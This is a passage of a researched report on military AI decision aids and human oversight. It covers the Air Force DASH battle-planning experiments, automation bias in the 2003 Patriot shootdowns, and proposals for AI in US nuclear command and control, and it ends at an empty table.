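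The 48% figure makes the earlier claims less reassuring. If battle managers did as badly in DASH 1 and DASH 2, software that only matched them was wrong about half the time. But the earlier tasks were different, and people may well have done better on them.

### Was the comparison in DASH 3 fair?

Ohlund himself gave many of the caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The Air Force deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under pressure. Most participants had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of guidance and weapons data beforehand, and people forgot or misremembered some of it, which was not a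 problem for the software.

The company behind the best program had also prepared its data unusually well, putting the spreadsheets into a consistent format and translating the written guidance into a form the program could use. This preparation was legitimate, and a military that bought the software could do the same before a war. It would be harder during a war, when new weapons arrive and the guidance changes.

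The Air Force judged the plans itself. It does not appear to have published its criteria, the number of plans or whether the judges knew which ones a machine had written. Judges who knew may have been harsher or more lenient on the machine's plans, and outsiders can't tell which way any bias affected the score. The official account also gives only the time needed to generate the plans, omitting the time judges spent checking them, which would help show whether the software saves time overall.

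Comparing the best program with typical people also makes the software look better than it is, because the winner of any contest has usually had some luck. Suppose seven equally skilled crews each write ten plans, and every plan has a 48% chance of being valid. The best crew will score about 70% on average. Luck of that size would not explain a score of 97%, so the best program probably was better than the crews at this task. The comparison is also useful in practice, because the Air Force can install the best program in every headquarters but cannot staff every headquarters with its best crew. It would still be worth testing the winning program on new problems to see whether it wins again.

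#### The weather problem

DASH 3 did not show whether the software had stopped making the kind of mistake Claude described. The simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers introduced it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Under those conditions, a program could score 97% and still produce a plan that sends an infrared weapon into cloud.

Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations (things the software makes up, such as an aircraft that does not exist) in DASH 3. This does not help much either, because software can leave something out of a plan without hallucinating, as it did with the infrared plan.

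Breaking Defense contrasted DASH 3 with "other recent Air Force tests" in which planning algorithms made subtle errors. DASH 2 was the test of this kind that it had reported in detail, so this is probably the same evidence again. One experiment, described by one general with one clear example, shows that subtle errors occur but gives little basis for estimating how common they are.

Finishing a workable plan also takes time. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, said some of the AI's outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. In the Air Force's model, writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. Ohlund said none of the companies' programs was ready for use by planning staffs.

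### The rounds of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three tasks in an experiment called MASH. One company's program proposed actions, another's matched weapons to them, and a third added the supporting aircraft and the timing. Space Force members joined the crews. According to *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), their job included testing the AI's logic and looking for its limits.

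Captain Adam Sochia said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and that with the software they could finish five or six in the same time. This may be the most useful number from the series, because he was counting finished tasks, so the time should include any checking his team did. A gain of five or six times is far below 400 times, and close to what the Army reported for its target search in 2021. But the figure is one officer's recollection in an official news story, his team had practised for a week, and nobody has published how many of the finished plans were valid.

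Linking programs can also compound errors. If each of the three is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will be right about 73% of the time. The real figure for MASH is not public. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data analysis was still under way and that early trends showed a significant gain in speed (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*).

Another DASH round took place in July 2026, according to a photo caption in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. G2Xchange, which tracks government contracts, lists its subject as "Posture and Sustain Assets", which includes assessing gaps, trade-offs and counter-moves. Henley said in the same announcement that this time software measured the crews' performance as they worked, with and without AI. Those measurements could show how much time checking takes, but the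 announcement gives no figures for speed or validity. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Judges will find it harder to agree on which plans are valid for such problems.

### How could anyone check 6,000 plans?

During DASH 2, two companies' programs each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in one hour, or about 300 solutions per problem. If a battle manager could check one solution every ten seconds, checking 6,000 would take nearly 17 hours, so it would take about 17 people to check one program's solutions as fast as it generated them.

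The assumed ten seconds per check is probably too short. To catch the infrared error, a battle manager has to notice what kind of sensor the weapon uses and then look up the weather over the target. If a careful check takes five minutes, checking 6,000 solutions would take 500 hours.

Nobody has to check every plan, because a commander needs only one good plan for each problem. The table shows how much work different choices would leave.

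| What the crew checks | Plans | At 10 seconds each | At 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 6,000 | 16 hours 40 minutes | 500 hours |
| A random sample | 100 | 17 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| The top three for each problem | 60 | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| The top one for each problem | 20 | 3 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |

At Claude's figure of 16 minutes per problem, a crew without AI would need 5 hours and 20 minutes for all 20 problems. If the same crew spent five minutes on each of the top three AI plans, it would save only about 20 minutes. (A crew's own plans need checking as well, which makes the AI look somewhat better. But people usually know why they wrote a plan the way they did, and have to reconstruct the reasons for somebody else's.)

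Ranking the plans cuts the checking work most. The DASH 2 programs could rank their recommendations by the commander's intent and the changing situation. But a program that fails to account for cloud when it writes plans may also fail to do so when it ranks them, and put a plan that relies on infrared at the top. The top three plans may also be near copies with the same fault, while a better plan ranked 40th goes unread.

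Ohlund told SIGNAL Media about an arrangement he called "human-on-the-loop", in which the computer sorts and prioritises everything and a person makes the final decisions. Under the terms used in the Air Force's doctrine note, this would still be human in the loop, but the person chooses only from the plans the computer presents after ranking them.

**Automatic rule checks** could remove bad plans before anyone sees them. A simple program could quickly reject every plan in which the aircraft runs out of fuel, the weapon cannot reach the target, or an infrared sensor has to look through cloud. One rule might remove many errors. If a single fix raises validity from 70% to 90%, a list of 6,000 plans contains 1,200 fewer bad ones.

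Rules catch only problems that somebody thought to write down, and they depend on correct data. A cloud rule fails if the forecast wrongly predicts clear skies. A crude rule can also reject good plans, since a pilot may be able to fly below the cloud and use the infrared weapon.

**Sampling** means checking a random selection to estimate how good the rest are. If a crew checks 100 plans and finds nothing wrong, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the plans are bad. On a list of 6,000, nearly 180 could still be bad. If a fault affected only six of the 6,000, the sample would miss all six about nine times out of ten. Sampling is therefore a good way to test a program before relying on it or after an update, but it cannot show whether the plan a commander is about to use is sound.

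A sensible crew would apply the rules first, then check the plans carefully in ranked order until it found one that worked. If 70% of the plans are valid and their errors are unrelated, it would check 1.4 plans on average. At five minutes each, that comes to about seven minutes per problem, less than half of the 16 minutes that people took without AI. Under the same assumptions about validity and errors, the AI plans would save time as long as each check took less than about 11 minutes.

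The software probably saves time, but far less than the headline figures suggest. It saves less still if the plans' errors are related, because one missing fact about the weather could spoil the first ten plans on the list, and the crew would have to reject them one by one.

The calculation also depends on the crew recognising bad plans. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager in DASH 2, said the software made him think of satellites and ships where he would normally have thought of aircraft, but that he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' systems. He is therefore least equipped to check the unfamiliar suggestions, which are a large part of the software's value.

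In September 2025, General Luke Cropsey proposed getting around this by starting with tasks narrow enough that people still have "a fairly good intuition" of what the answer should look like, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. The weapon-matching task in DASH 2 was fairly narrow. Later experiments have moved towards longer chains of decisions and more ambiguous problems, where that intuition is likely to be weaker.

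## How often do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Checking AI plans saves time only if the crew can tell the bad plans from the good ones. People err both by following wrong advice (automation bias) and by rejecting correct advice (algorithm aversion). They sometimes reject correct advice even when they have evidence that the machine is more reliable than they are.

Automation bias can lead to an error of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong output, as when a driver follows a navigation app onto a flooded road. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Before the strike on the school at Minab, staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence, so they may have made an error of omission.

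People can also miss the mistakes of simple software. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how the British Post Office wrongfully prosecuted 736 people who ran its branches. The Post Office's accounting software was faulty, but officials more readily believed that hundreds of these people were stealing.

### Why careful people miss errors

According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a NATO working group listed five things a person needs for meaningful control of an AI: freedom to choose, the ability to affect what the system does, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict how the system will behave. A reviewer with full authority to overrule the system can still lack the last three.

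Time pressure is the simplest problem. Someone with ten seconds can look at the screen but can't phone another unit or open an older satellite image.

Long runs of correct outputs also make people less careful. If a program is right 999 times out of 1,000, a reviewer who approves everything without looking will almost never notice that she has stopped checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 research review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

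A more accurate program can be safer overall even if people catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose one program is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers catch 80% of its errors, so 2% of its outputs are errors that get through. A better program is wrong 1% of the time, but its reviewers have relaxed and catch only 20% of its errors, so 0.8% get through. The better program is safer, but its reviewers contribute much less to that safety than their presence suggests.

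If 49 of every 50 alerts are false, reviewers get used to dismissing them and may dismiss the real one too. Too many alerts at once can also hide the important one. When Air France Flight 447 stalled over the Atlantic in 2009, the many warnings made it very hard for the pilots to recognise what was happening.

Finally, the reviewer may have only the machine's information, so she can judge whether a label is plausible but cannot check whether it is true. The crew of a Patriot missile battery was close to this position in March 2003.

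### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is the US Army's main defence against ballistic missiles. Its radar tracks objects in the air, its computer classifies them, and it can fire with or without an operator's approval. In the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both men on board.

According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared on their radar display, indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

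The crew's main check was Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), which sends a radio query to an aircraft and waits for a coded reply, but they got no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power loss that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry thought this made the accident more likely, although a power loss would presumably have disabled that mode too.

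A missile would not have replied either, so the lack of a reply seemed to confirm the symbol. A wider picture of the air traffic might have raised doubts, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery.

The computer made its mistake because its definition of an anti-radiation missile was broad enough to cover weapons from all over the world, and a Tornado descending towards its base fitted it. The inquiry thought the definition should have covered only the known threat from Iraq. It also criticised the training, which taught crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, without focusing on how to recognise false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, though waiting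 could have killed them if it had been a missile.

US Central Command found that the crew had followed procedures and had not been negligent (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). If so, a more obedient crew would not have changed the outcome.

Later in the war, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Army had already introduced safety measures meant to put people firmly in control, according to Breaking Defense. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for 35 years, wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". In some of the 2003 incidents, the Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack without catching that the aircraft had been wrongly identified.

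#### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Patriot's overall record in the war was good. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. Breaking Defense reports 11 launches in total, two of which hit allied aircraft. If the other nine were aimed at the missiles, precision was 82%, and recall was 100% for missiles that threatened defended areas.

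Those scores would be excellent for most of the software that searches satellite images, but they were bad for a weapon operating among so many friendly aircraft. The coalition flew about 41,000 flights in 30 days, more than 4,000 for every attacking missile. The board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot batteries in the field could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a tiny error rate would have led to shootdowns.

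Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* concludes that automation and its speed alone were probably enough to cause the Tornado shootdown, though other safeguards might have prevented it. That seems a little too strong, because a reply from the Tornado's encrypted IFF would have stopped the computer from classifying the aircraft as a missile.

The investigations led to changes on both sides. The British inquiry made 12 recommendations, including closer coordination between airspace planners and the people who run operations. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft should test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and the cockpit should show a warning for every type of IFF failure. In May 2004 the ministry said it was carrying these out.

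The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control of the Patriot's major actions, which would require new software, displays and training. It also called for better links between air-defence systems and safe corridors for returning aircraft. Training exercises had already shown that the encrypted IFF worked poorly, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the will and money to fix it.

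In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding traces military accidents further back, to the way the armed forces buy and develop software. In an earlier Patriot accident, the computer tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran, a fault crews could not have corrected however closely they watched the console. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but did not hurry to install it because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without a reboot.

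### How the Navy uses Aegis

The Navy's Aegis system defends ships against aircraft and missiles and, like the Army's Patriot, can fire without a human order. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare the two systems because they work in similar ways but the services use them differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default mode. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify each radar track, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode.

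Navy training also encouraged more doubt. According to a 1991 manual, IFF equipment might be faulty, and crews should get more units to look at an aircraft that did not reply. But if time was short and there was still no correct reply, they had to assume the aircraft was an enemy. The Patriot crew had one minute and no reply, so the Navy's rule might have led to the same decision.

The Navy's worst case came before that manual, in July 1988, when the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting Iranian vessels, killing nearly 300 people. The crew reported a descending military aircraft, although Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian one.

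It is unclear whether this was algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that the crew rejected the system's output, while Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. Prevention depends on which account is right, because sailors who distrust a correct display need reasons to trust it, while those who misread it under stress need a clearer display or a calmer colleague to read it aloud.

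One famous disaster on each side can't show which service's practice is safer, but the comparison does show that a military can change how people oversee a machine after buying it. This partly counters the argument in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. But ARI is right about the parts that matter most in a one-minute decision. An officer can change the crew's instructions overnight, but not what the display shows or which other sensors it is connected to.

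### Experiments on friend and foe

Accidents show how people fail to catch a machine's mistakes, but estimating how often they fail requires experiments. In 2022 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran one with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

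People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may therefore make people more likely to follow its advice than no knowledge would. But changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because about half of the advice was right.

In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it into an error 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the civilians, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores. (The study's more prominent figures, 3.9% and 9.0%,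 are lower because they also count the rounds in which the advice was right.)

The gap is large, but the cadets made only 20 such errors, and the 95% confidence interval for their rate runs from 4.4% to 12.1%. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjustment should account for some of this difference in skill, but it can't show whether the gap comes from military training, an interest in technology or the kind of student who enters West Point.

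The study also reports that both groups showed algorithm aversion in about 45% of rounds. This figure probably does not measure how often people reject good advice. The calculation uses about as many rounds as it would if it included every easy round with AI advice, whether or not the AI disagreed with the participant. If so, participants who had already given the right answer and kept it were counted as averse to the algorithm.

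Neither survey closely resembled war. The cadets were volunteers who received a little course credit, the "AI" was a message on a screen, and no lives were at stake. Because half the advice was wrong, participants never saw the long runs of correct outputs that make people stop checking. Real operators might therefore do worse, though they would also have more training on the system and stronger reasons to be careful.

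### When does a person improve the machine's answer?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. Participants included doctors, students and people recruited online for small paid tasks.

The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people without it, with a g of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI beat about 74% of the people working alone. But people with AI did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, with a g of −0.23.

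The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding people made its results worse (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which the AI was 73% accurate on different tasks. People identified 81% of bird pictures correctly alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews only 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI's 73%. The likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the machine.

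The Army's 2021 target search fits this pattern, because people alone beat the AI and the combination beat both. In DASH 3, people could instead make the results worse. The best program's plans were valid about twice as often as people's, so a crew may well throw out good plans and keep some of the bad ones. This is a prediction from experiments on other tasks, because the Air Force has not published a test of it. Those experiments also predate today's AI models, and with a stronger model, people would make the results worse on more tasks.

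#### The comparison with unaided people

Defenders of military AI often point out that people make mistakes without it too, as the *Vincennes* crew did with a correct display in front of them. This is a good objection. Suppose analysts working alone misidentify ten vehicles in 100. With AI they misidentify six, including two they get wrong because the software misled them. Investigators would rightly attribute those two errors to automation bias, but removing the software would cause four more errors overall.

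The fair comparison for a new system is with people doing the same job in the same time without it, and the pooled experiments suggest that AI usually does better. There are two reasons to be careful about applying this result to war. First, an average counts every error equally, but the Patriot's two errors mattered far more than two missed trucks would have. Second, software repeats its errors in every unit that uses it, whereas tired analysts make somewhat different mistakes. An overly broad definition of a missile, for example, can endanger friendly aircraft wherever the software is installed.

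### Remedies and what they cost

One person would need about two hours and 47 minutes to review 1,000 AI identifications at ten seconds each.

Training doesn't add to that time, because people do it beforehand. The West Point results are consistent with a benefit from training, but the Patriot crew were also fully trained, and they had learned to trust the system. Practice with the system's actual errors probably matters more than training in general. *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* (Ryseff, 2024) recommends putting prototype AIs into exercises so that soldiers learn their strengths and weaknesses, as they would with a human colleague. Each software update could make some of that experience out of date, and pilots working with uncrewed wingmen will have the same problem.

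Showing the machine's uncertainty also adds little time. If each confidence score takes a second to read, the review gets 17 minutes longer. But Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither confidence scores nor explanations made a significant difference to how well people and AI did together. Ryseff argues that explanations make people defer to the AI without making the team more accurate. People who don't know the right answer can't tell from an explanation whether the machine is correct, only that its work seems thorough.

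Some evidence suggests that trained people make more use of information about how well an adviser has been tested. The West Point cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested, and 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The comparable civilians responded almost the same way to both descriptions. In the experiment, the adviser was wrong just as often under either description, so the description was no help. In a real system it should be informative, so the cadets' habit is probably a good one.

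Reviewers could also record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This prevents the machine's answer from shaping their first impression, and it leaves a record of how often the two disagree. All the participants in the aircraft surveys did this, and some still switched from correct answers to wrong ones. The surveys can't show how much it helped, because no group saw the advice first. The time this adds depends on the task. Judging an aircraft shape takes seven to ten seconds, which could double the length of the imagined review. Reviewers of battle plans would have to write their own plan first, which would use up all the time saved.

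Another option is to plant known errors among the real outputs. Airport screening software does something similar by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. Twenty planted errors would add just over three minutes to the review. If the team caught 16 of them, its commander would know that the team was catching between about 60% and 90% of errors of that type. Planting errors also breaks up the long runs of correct outputs, which should help people stay alert.

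Planting targets is dangerous because someone could attack one that stays on the list. The test also covers only the errors that its designers think of. Planting mislabelled trucks, for example, would not have tested whether staff could spot a school that the database listed as a barracks.

Adding a second reviewer takes the most work of any remedy, another two hours and 47 minutes, but it need not delay the answer if both people work at the same time. If each misses 20% of the errors and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of the errors will get past both. But if either can reject an item, and each wrongly rejects 5% of the correct ones, together they will reject almost 10% of the correct items.

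Two reviewers will often miss the same errors. If they consult the same outdated database, they will make the same mistake, and the second may relax because the first has already approved. Aegis ships use a form of double-checking when several sailors identify a track, but the *Vincennes* showed that a whole crew can be wrong together. A second reviewer therefore helps most when he has a different source of information and doesn't know what the first one decided. A commander could save time by using him only for identifications that would lead to a strike.

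Ryseff also suggests changing the AI to look for what people would miss. A program that finds fewer roadside bombs, but only those that people would miss, adds more than one that scores well by finding bombs people could have spotted anyway. Its detections would also be harder to check, because a soldier who can't see the bomb has only the program's output to go on.

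## Which parts of nuclear decision-making could people share with AI?

Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons, but many other people and machines determine what the president knows when deciding and whether the order arrives. Together they make up nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which has more than 200 components, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*.

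A response to a missile attack would go through seven stages. Sensors detect a launch, and warning centres work out what it is. Senior officers hold a conference to assess whether the country is under attack. Advisers present the president with options. The president gives an order, officers authenticate it, and crews carry it out. If missiles are already in the air, all this has to happen within minutes. In other crises leaders may have days or weeks, as Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, points out. (He is the retired Air Force general who was an early head of Project Maven.)

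In CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025), Sarah Mineiro, an associate of the think tank's aerospace security project, described two demands on this system. The weapons must always be available if the president orders their use, and they must never be used by accident or without that order. It is useful to sort the jobs AI might take on by which demand a failure would threaten. A broken radio mostly threatens the first, while a false report of an attack threatens the second.

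### Detecting and assessing an attack

Satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine, and radars track the missile later in its flight. Mishra and Reiner (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that missile-warning systems already use rule-based software to identify a launch and its trajectory, then pass the result to human operators to validate. People write the rules in advance, and the same data always produce the same answer. If the answer is wrong, engineers can look for the rule that caused it. Finding the cause is much harder in software that has learned its own patterns from examples.

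People disagree about whether AI is already in NC3, mostly because they define AI differently. Mineiro said in January 2025 that AI was in use across almost the entire system. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. Mineiro was using a US legal definition that covers machines that make predictions or recommendations for goals set by people, so rule-based warning software probably counts. Shanahan presumably had newer learning systems in mind. Even so, his claim is hard to reconcile with Strategic Command's March 2025 statement to Congress about adopting AI and machine learning "into the nuclear systems architecture".

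*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software for missile warning that Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. Agahi also suggests that AI could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect readings that point to a faulty sensor.

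A filter for false tracks raises precision but can lower recall, because it may discard a real missile. Losing three tracks would hardly affect the warning of a 300-missile attack, but if an enemy fired only one missile, losing its track could mean having no warning. The software would be safer if it marked doubtful tracks and left them on the operator's screen.

The next stage is the warning centre, where operators combine reports from many sensors. NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, has a system called Pathfinder that merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. This data used to stay in separate systems. According to Mishra and Reiner, NORAD reports that operators can now assess threats faster. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that looks for commercial technology, announced plans for software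 that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and highlight connections that analysts might miss.

At the assessment conference, officers have to judge what the launch means. A computer can project a missile's path to its likely target, but the path alone does not show whether a government ordered the launch, a local commander acted alone, or a test went wrong. Agahi argues that this judgement takes political and military context that AI may lack. No US official appears to have proposed handing this judgement to software.

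### Preparing the president's options

Strategic Command (STRATCOM) runs US nuclear operations and is responsible for NC3, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*. General Anthony Cotton, its commander from 2022 to 2025, wanted AI to sort surveillance data, track the status of his forces, and help his staff prepare options. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) quotes him as saying in November 2024 that if a president asked for a plan, he would much rather come back with options in "a couple of minutes" than in a couple of hours. He promised that STRATCOM would never have a WOPR, the computer that almost starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

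In his example, Cotton was probably thinking of a slower crisis than a surprise attack, one in which the president asks for something that the existing plans do not include. In a surprise attack, a staff that needed a couple of hours would be too late, because an intercontinental missile leaves about 25 to 30 minutes for a response, by Mineiro's estimate. The military writes options for that case in advance, and an aide carries them wherever the president goes.

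In such a crisis, software could quickly list which submarines are in range and which bombers are ready to fly. If it wrote a new attack plan, though, people would have to check the plan, as in the Air Force's DASH experiments, and a nuclear plan would need more checks than most. The staff would need more than a couple of minutes to carefully confirm what is at the target, estimate how many people the explosion and fallout would kill, and assess whether the missile's path could make a third country think it was under attack.

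The advisers still have to decide which options to show the president and explain what each would do. A president may never have thought about these choices before, so how the advisers present the options could matter as much as the options themselves. A program that ranked the options would therefore influence the decision even if the president made the final choice.

### Giving and carrying out the order

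To give the order, the president chooses an option and confirms his identity with a code, which officers at a military command centre check. This authentication can confirm that the order came from the president, but not that his information was correct. Officials do not appear to want AI involved in either the decision or the authentication. At an Air & Space Forces Association conference in March 2025, Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, who oversaw nuclear matters on the Air Force staff, said there would "always be a human making the decision", and that this would be the president.

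#### Message routing

The order then has to reach submarines, bombers and missile silos. At the same conference, Major General Ty Neuman, head of plans at Air Force Global Strike Command, proposed that AI choose the fastest and most secure route for the message. He expected a network with signals going in a hundred directions, some of them compromised, and thought no human operator could tell which routes were safe.

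But Neuman also wanted a human in the loop, because nobody can rely on an AI's output if its data are corrupt. In his account, the person makes sure that the transmitted data are "exactly right". A person can use codes to check whether the message arrived complete and unaltered. This task is narrower and probably more realistic than checking the AI's choice of route, which operators can't do if they can't judge the routes themselves.

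Routing is a fairly good job for AI because its errors mostly threaten the "always", by delaying or losing an order. The network can reduce that risk by sending copies along several routes. A routing error should not create a false order, because crews have to authenticate whatever they receive. The main danger is that an enemy who disabled the routing software could block every message at once. Mineiro described a "thin line" of communications that has to survive a nuclear strike, and it would make sense for that part to work without AI.

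When the message arrives, the crews compare its codes with codes they already hold. By design, no officer can launch a land-based missile alone. Once the missile leaves the silo, its guidance system steers it, and no one can call it back.

#### Maintenance and cybersecurity

Maintenance is the least controversial use. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force's acquisition command told the conference that AI could use historical data to predict when NC3 equipment will need work and to plan upgrades. Mishra and Reiner list predictive maintenance among the uses that already exist. If the software is wrong, a technician may replace a good part or fail to replace a bad one, but the technician usually has time to inspect the part.

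Cybersecurity is somewhat riskier. A program that watches for intruders can be very useful, but if it can also disconnect equipment, a false alarm could cut off a working radar. Operators could let the program raise alerts but decide for themselves whether to disconnect anything.

The Federation of American Scientists similarly considers AI models of ageing warheads less dangerous than AI in early warning or decision support, although a poorly protected model could leak secret weapons data.

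### What the commanders have said since 2024

In October 2024, Cotton told an intelligence conference that STRATCOM was developing "human-led decision support tools" that used AI, but that AI must never make the decisions. The Federation of American Scientists says he also wanted research into how AI errors could spread through nuclear decision-making. In its March 2025 statement to Congress, STRATCOM asked for data scientists and promised that AI would remain under human authority.

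Mishra and Reiner see a marked shift since the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which did not mention AI directly and referred only to new technologies for displaying information and analysing data. They conclude that the integration of AI is gaining momentum. But some of the change may be in vocabulary, since what was called a data analysis program in 2018 could easily be called an AI tool in 2025.

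The Air Force's doctrine note on AI also says that nuclear deterrence needs human judgement. The note isn't binding, so it is better evidence of the Air Force's views than of what its systems will do.

Admiral Richard Correll succeeded Cotton as head of STRATCOM in late 2025. *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2025) describes his interest in technology as a continuation of Cotton's. At the command's 2026 Deterrence Symposium, Correll said that the Pentagon was modernising NC3 and integrating AI and autonomous systems while maintaining a credible deterrent (Salem, *STRATCOM*). He mentioned the two projects together, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the AI will go into NC3. In remarks published in GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he also called for protecting the integrity of the information behind operational decisions,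 a concern close to Neuman's worry about corrupt data.

The pace may be slower than these speeches suggest. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They cite NC3 cybersecurity as an example of nuclear work that continues.

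### What the promises of human control cover

US officials often say that a human will stay in the loop, but the formal commitments differ in what they require.

The Biden administration made the broadest commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to what happens before the decision. STRATCOM used the same wording in March 2025, so the commitment survived the change of president at least until then. No public statement seems to have withdrawn it since.

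Britain, France and the United States made a similar promise in a 2022 United Nations working paper, although Shanahan notes that it does not mention AI. He also found that a draft of the State Department's political declaration on military AI called for human control of actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

In Lima in November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not binding, and it is narrower than the American policy because it covers only that decision. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former US officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire discuss why the statement is only a starting point. Vaddi recalls that nuclear specialists wondered why they should discuss AI when they had so many other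 problems, such as delays in replacing old weapons.

In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress set out a policy that the use of AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in executing the president's nuclear decisions. "Positive" presumably means that a person has to do something to make the launch happen. If so, a system that launched unless somebody stopped it would violate the policy, even with a human on the loop. But the section is about executing decisions, and the words that the Federation of American Scientists quotes do not cover the information used to make them.

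A stricter rule was still a draft in mid-November 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the act for fiscal year 2027 would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association. Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to also ban using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons. If Congress passed the committee's text, AI could therefore still help write the options Cotton described.

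| Commitment | What people must control | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
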